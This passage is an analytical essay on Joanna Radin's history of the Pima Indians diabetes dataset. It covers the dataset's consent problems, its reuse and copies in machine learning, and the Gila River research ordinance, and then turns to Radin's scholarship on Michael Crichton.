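Radin does not identify any woman whom the benchmark injured, and it is hard to see how comparing two algorithms on rows without names could injure one. Someone who thinks research ethics is only about preventing injury to individuals could reasonably see no ethical problem. The case for harm to the community is stronger, because the dataset's title still identifies it. Thousands of students and programmers may know the Akimel O'odham only as a people with diabetes, and by a name that others gave them.

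Programmers who use the data for its apparent purpose can also put patients at risk. In *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025) observe that studies using Pima data have often ignored the unusually high rate of diabetes in that population. They give the example of a test that catches 90% of sick people and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. If 40% of the population has the disease, three quarters of the people who test positive are sick. If only 10% has it, one third are, although the test is the same. They also warn that algorithms trained on biased data could reinforce stereotypes about American Indians.

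The false alarms would occur only if someone used such a program, and most would affect people outside Gila River. That risk is a good reason to label the dataset carefully, but it does not show that the reuse has already hurt the women in it. Radin's complaint about control, however, does not depend on injury. A hospital that gave away patients' records without asking would have wronged them even if no harm followed.

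### The link to manhole fires

The article's most memorable claim is that researchers used the Pima data to refine algorithms for predicting manhole fires. Radin cites two data mining textbooks there, from 1998 and 2001. They can support the general point that people used such datasets for many purposes, but they cannot document the Con Edison work on manhole fires, because the papers Radin cites on that work are from 2011 and 2012.

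Radin's better evidence is the conversation, since Rudin was in a position to know what she used. Rudin's publications support the claim only in part. Ertekin and Rudin's *On Equivalence Relationships Between Classification and Ranking Algorithms* (2011) tested methods for ranking items by priority, as a company must do when deciding which manholes to inspect first. It used four datasets from the UCI repository, none of them Pima. Rudin's *The P-Norm Push* (2009), which introduced one of those methods, used datasets that include one on the ionosphere and another on housing in Boston. After Radin's article, Rudin and Wang's *Direct Learning to Rank and Rerank* (2018) reported results on the Pima data for several methods, including the P-Norm Push.

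Researchers often try an algorithm on more datasets than they report, so Rudin may well have used Pima earlier, but the data could only have helped show that a general method worked. Predicting fires in New York still required training the program on records of the city's cables and manholes. It is safer to say that a researcher who worked on manhole fires also used Pima as test data. This weaker claim is enough for Radin's argument, which requires only that the data were used in a way the women had no reason to expect.

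### Unanswered requests and the 2009 ordinance

Radin wanted to know what people at Gila River thought about this. She wrote to the head of the community's health committee, with a reference from a trusted colleague, but got no reply. Non-Indigenous health workers with long ties to the community did not reply either. About ten years earlier, Rachel Winer, a Yale undergraduate, had managed to interview people from both groups for her senior thesis.

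Radin suggests that the silence might be a form of refusal. The term comes from the anthropologist Audra Simpson, who found that some Mohawk people would not answer certain questions and came to see this as a political act. In Simpson's words, refusals "tell us when to stop". But Simpson was describing people who resisted her questions during her research with them. An unanswered letter is much harder to interpret, because the recipient may have objected to the project or may have been busy. The theory fits the health workers' silence even less well, since their community's sovereignty was not at stake.

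Radin anticipates some of this, writing that her conclusions are only the "partial perspective of a non-Indigenous historian of medicine" and that nobody should take the article as a statement of what residents believe. She also did not want to treat the lack of a reply as a lack of interest. Dropping the subject would have left Indigenous people out of the history of computing again. She offers the article as an invitation to the Akimel O'odham and to machine learning researchers, which is sensible when the people most concerned have not commented.

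The Gila River Indian Community's *Medical and Health Care Research Ordinance*, which its council passed 16 to 0 in April 2009, is firmer evidence of the community's views. The council found that researchers had worked in ways that did not respect human dignity or the community's interest in its own culture. Medical researchers now need a permit from a local committee and must explain who will own the data, what control the community will have over future uses, and what will happen to leftover specimens. The community can exclude violators from the reservation, and its court can impose penalties of up to $10,000.

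Radin cites the ordinance in support of people's right not to speak with her, although she acknowledges in a footnote that it does not cover social science. The ordinance also allows medical research, which the council says it values. In its instructions to applicants, the Gila River Indian Community writes that it has "contributed much to the advancement of medicine" and expects the benefit to be mutual. Applicants pay a fee and usually give a presentation, where they answer questions about what the community will gain. This process is closer to bargaining than to silence and gives future researchers more practical guidance than the idea of refusal does.

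The ordinance might even apply to old data. It covers medical research on materials "wherever located" if the community has a claim to own or control them, as far as outside law allows. The community would have to establish such a claim over a file that Sigillito donated 19 years before the council voted. If it did, a researcher using the 768 rows to build a diabetes test might need a permit, but one using them to evaluate a program for ranking manholes probably would not.

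## Response from machine learning researchers, and the work on Michael Crichton

Radin offered her article on the Pima data partly as an invitation to machine learning researchers. People who study datasets took up the invitation most directly. Researchers who just want a small table for testing a program seem to have carried on much as before.

### Surveys of datasets

Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, surveyed criticism of how their field collects and uses data. Much of it concerns what datasets contain, such as face collections with too few dark-skinned people. In a later discussion of reuse, they cite Radin's article for their main example of data that researchers brought into machine learning from elsewhere. They retell her history of the Gila River study and add that people have used the dataset thousands of times as a "toy" task, meaning a small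 exercise whose answer isn't needed.

They also observe that Radin pays more attention to how the data came to exist than to how people later used it. That is accurate, and it limits what her article can show about machine learning. She describes in some detail how a clinic's records became a computer file, but says much less about what programmers did with the file. Paullada and colleagues quote her claim that the data refined algorithms unrelated to diabetes or bodies, but offer no further evidence for it.

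Their other example is surveillance footage from Duke University. Eight cameras filmed people on the campus in 2014 without their consent, and the footage went to researchers in the United States, Europe and China. After the *Financial Times* reported on it, the official copy was taken offline on June 2, 2019, but other copies stayed in circulation and scientists kept publishing research that used them.

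Paullada and colleagues are especially concerned about reuse that a dataset's original curators would find objectionable. That concern doesn't fit the Pima data very well, because a scientist at Johns Hopkins made the file public by donating it. The people with grounds to object were the patients, and a rule protecting the curators' wishes would not have helped them.

Paullada and colleagues want future datasets to stay close to their original contexts, and they accept that these would be smaller and cost more. They also think machine learning researchers could learn from medicine about handling information on human subjects. The Pima dataset fits this advice awkwardly, because it is already tiny and came from medicine. If Radin is right, the trouble began when the file was passed on to others, so their most relevant advice is that whoever distributes data should respect the rights of the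 people it describes.

A second, more practical survey covered research on algorithmic fairness, which tests whether algorithms treat some groups worse than others. Researchers in this field often know little about the data they test on, so *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles and briefly described each of 226 datasets. The most popular, an extract from a US census survey, appeared in 118 articles. The Pima data appeared in fewer than ten, probably because everyone in the table is a Pima woman, so fairness researchers can't use it to compare sexes or ethnic groups.

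Fabris and colleagues describe the field as having a "documentation debt": some datasets have never been properly described, and others have descriptions that the people using the data haven't seen. For example, researchers keep testing for sex discrimination on a set of German credit records, although existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the file.

Radin documented the Pima data at length in 2017, but in a history journal that few programmers read. Fabris and colleagues cite her in their entry on the dataset, where programmers might come across the reference. The same entry links to a copy of the data on Kaggle, a website where programmers share data and compete at prediction, so readers can still get the data without reading Radin's article.

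### The missing original and its copies

The link to Kaggle was useful because the original was gone. Fabris and colleagues report that the entry in the UCI repository is no longer available. The R Project, which supports a free programming language for statistics, hosts a manual for a software package that includes its own copy of the data. According to the manual, the repository no longer seems to have the data.

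Neither source gives a date or reason for the dataset's removal. Paullada and colleagues described it as still in the repository in 2020, so either it was removed in the next two years or their description was already out of date. They also report that an audit of TinyImages, a large image collection, prompted its complete removal. But neither account of the Pima data links its removal to Radin's article or to a request from Gila River.

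The R manual also makes clear that the file has missing values. Some of the women are recorded with a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, which is impossible in a living person, so the zeros must stand for missing measurements. The averages in the dataset's official description include such zeros, so the figures for insulin and skin fold thickness are too low. The R package offers a second version that marks the impossible zeros as missing. A nurse would have recognized the problem immediately, which lends some support to Radin's view that people should know where their data came from.

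OpenML, another public site for sharing datasets, has several versions of the Pima diabetes dataset. TorchUncertainty, a library of machine learning code, uses one of them and still labels it in its source code as the UCI dataset, though the library's developers warn users to check the license. Onur Yildirim's *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset* and Dustin Carrion's *Pima-Indians-Diabetes* appeared on OpenML on consecutive days in March 2022. Both are labeled CC0, which means that the data is in the public domain and anyone may use it for any purpose.

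The "public domain" label may well be correct about copyright, since American law generally gives no copyright to the work of federal agencies, but it doesn't address whether the women agreed. Paullada and colleagues make the general point that data can be free of copyright problems and still raise questions of privacy and consent. A programmer who sees "public domain" could easily assume that it settles those questions too, which is close to what Radin meant when she compared free data with land that settlers called empty.

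The spread of copies also makes the dataset a worse benchmark. Yildirim altered the data before uploading it and reported an accuracy of 92.86%. Nobody can fairly compare that with the 76% from 1988 without knowing the alterations.

Researchers still use the data. *MetaExplainer* (2025) presents a system that explains an AI program's decisions to its users. Its developers demonstrated it on the Pima data because they wanted a simple, well-cited medical dataset with one thing to predict. Of the three standard methods they tried, logistic regression did best, with an F1 score of 0.77. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms. This use is closer to the data's original purpose than ranking manholes is, since a doctor might want such explanations.

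But the paragraph introducing the data places the women in New Mexico as well as Arizona, and gives the year as 1988. The study was only in Arizona, and 1988 is the year the ADAP team published its results. The paragraph also doesn't mention consent. None of this affects the test of the software, which may be why nobody corrected the mistakes.

Maass and Storey (2021), in *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning*, are a partial exception. They use the Kaggle copy but say that publishing results would probably require the Pima people's consent. They write about conceptual modeling, in which designers agree on a formal description of some part of the world before building software for it. Perhaps someone who has to write down what each column stands for is more likely to ask whose measurements they are. They also seem to mean consent from the Pima as a people, which is closer to the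 permit that Gila River requires of medical researchers than to a signature from each of the 768 women.

If the community wanted the data withdrawn today, it would have to ask each site separately, and it could do little about copies on people's own computers. The Duke footage suggests that even a successful request wouldn't stop researchers from publishing work that uses the data. It might be more practical to ask the remaining hosts to display the dataset's history and the name Akimel O'odham, so that people at least see both when they download it.

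### Michael Crichton

Radin is also studying Michael Crichton, a writer who influenced what the public expects of biology. She is writing a book about him and his impact on science and medicine, according to Yale News' *Exploring Michael Crichton and his impact on public perceptions of science*. In her profile for Women Also Know History, she says the book will use his career to rewrite the history of ideas about risk, facts, gender and expertise. Before her doctorate, she studied science communication at Cornell and worked as a risk communication specialist, according to the biography published with her talk *Digital Dystopias*.

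Radin's work on Crichton is related to her research on frozen blood. In *Jurassic Park*, scientists recreate dinosaurs using DNA from blood that biting insects had swallowed before amber preserved them, so the plot depends on a new use for very old blood. Some of the scientists at the center of Radin's dissertation had also taught Crichton at Harvard. She describes this coincidence in *Michael Crichton*, an essay for *The Yale Review* that appeared in print as *Media's Auras* (2025).

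Crichton often wrote about who should control research. In *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), he warned against letting a secret group of scientists make decisions about germ warfare. In *A Case of Need*, published under a pseudonym five years before the US Supreme Court established a right to abortion, he made a scientific argument for allowing abortion and added seven appendices on moral problems in medicine. Radin points out that he was defending a male doctor's right to perform the operation, as opposed to a woman's right to have one. Despite his distrust of scientific authority, he still assumed that male doctors would decide.

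When Radin reread Crichton's novels as a graduate student, she found that he had already absorbed her professors' ideas. The chaos theorist in *Jurassic Park* gives a speech based on one feminist scholar's observation that new household technology had created more work for mothers. In *Next* (2006), Crichton cited her adviser's adviser on the lack of regulation in the medical market for human remains.

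In *Next*, Crichton borrowed from scholars in a fairly straightforward way. *Science Studies Fiction: Michael Crichton and the Postwar History of Reality* (2018), an unsigned conference abstract that is probably Radin's, argues that he also used scholars' ideas for ends that many of them disliked. It calls him an "apt pupil" of science studies, the field that examines how scientists come to accept something as a fact. Feminist scholars in the field had asked who gets believed, and why. According to the abstract, Crichton used the field's criticism of facts to defend an ideal of science without politics.

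The best example is *State of Fear*, Michael Crichton's 2004 novel about climate change. Neoconservatives welcomed it as a commentary on the misuse of facts to frighten people. Radin has compared it with *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway exposed the disinformation used against climate science. She found that both books relied on the techniques of science studies, and that academics in the field criticized both.

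The comparison helps explain how these techniques reached a large public. It doesn't imply that the two books are equally sound on the climate, where the evidence supported Oreskes and Conway. It also doesn't show that science studies caused the doubt. Oreskes and Conway documented that companies had already been spreading doubt for decades to protect their products.

It is harder to establish how far Crichton changed science itself. Radin's article, subtitled "How Michael Crichton Colonized the Future of Science and Technology", appeared in *Osiris, Volume 34*, a 2019 collection on science fiction. In *Presenting Futures Past*, the collection's editors, Rees and Morus, write that historians had until recently done little with science fiction, even as other kinds of literature gained attention.

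In the *Yale Review* essay, Radin's main evidence for Crichton's influence is her own experience. She read his books while attending science fairs and camps, and later became a historian of the research world he had trained in. She calls him a "cultural forever chemical" and describes trying to commune with him, encouraged by his own experiments with tarot and aura reading. A library database classifies the essay as a short story. The essay vividly describes how Crichton affected Radin, but "colonized" is a claim about science and technology as a whole. To support it, a historian would want cases in which researchers or their funders made different decisions because of his books.

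### Computers and the press

Crichton also wrote nonfiction articles about computers, and Radin gave a talk on them at a one-day conference on how people use imagined futures, held at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. According to the institute's summary of *Digital Dystopias*, the metaphors in these articles are even more terrifying than his dinosaurs.

Crichton had hopes for computers too. At fifty, he told the National Press Club that the American mass media had shoddy standards and polarized the public, and he presented the internet as a better way to get information. *Wired* reprinted the speech as "Mediasaurus". If he expected the internet to polarize people less, he was badly wrong. Radin also hears resentment in the speech, because critics had attacked his portrayal of women and minorities and he was wary of a world in which men like him were no longer in charge.

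In the same speech, Crichton said he tried to find the "current fantasy", the novelist Ken Kesey's phrase for an idea that is just starting to circulate. Radin thinks an artist with enough publicity can sometimes turn such an idea into reality. Crichton was guessing about the public much as the blood collectors had guessed about later scientists, but a best-seller could help his guess come true.

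Radin has also written about technology for general readers, including a 2016 essay, "Where Nothing Can Possibly Go Worng", for *The New Inquiry*, a magazine of cultural criticism. The misspelled phrase comes from the advertising for *Westworld*, Crichton's 1973 film about a theme park whose robots start killing the guests.

Her 2018 *Washington Post* article on Congress and Mark Zuckerberg came out after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Most had never used the quiz app that collected the data, but were friends of people who had.

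Radin mentions artificial intelligence only once in the *Yale Review* essay, in a remark about a word processor that changed "mediasaurus" to "medias auras". She takes no position there on the risks of current AI systems.
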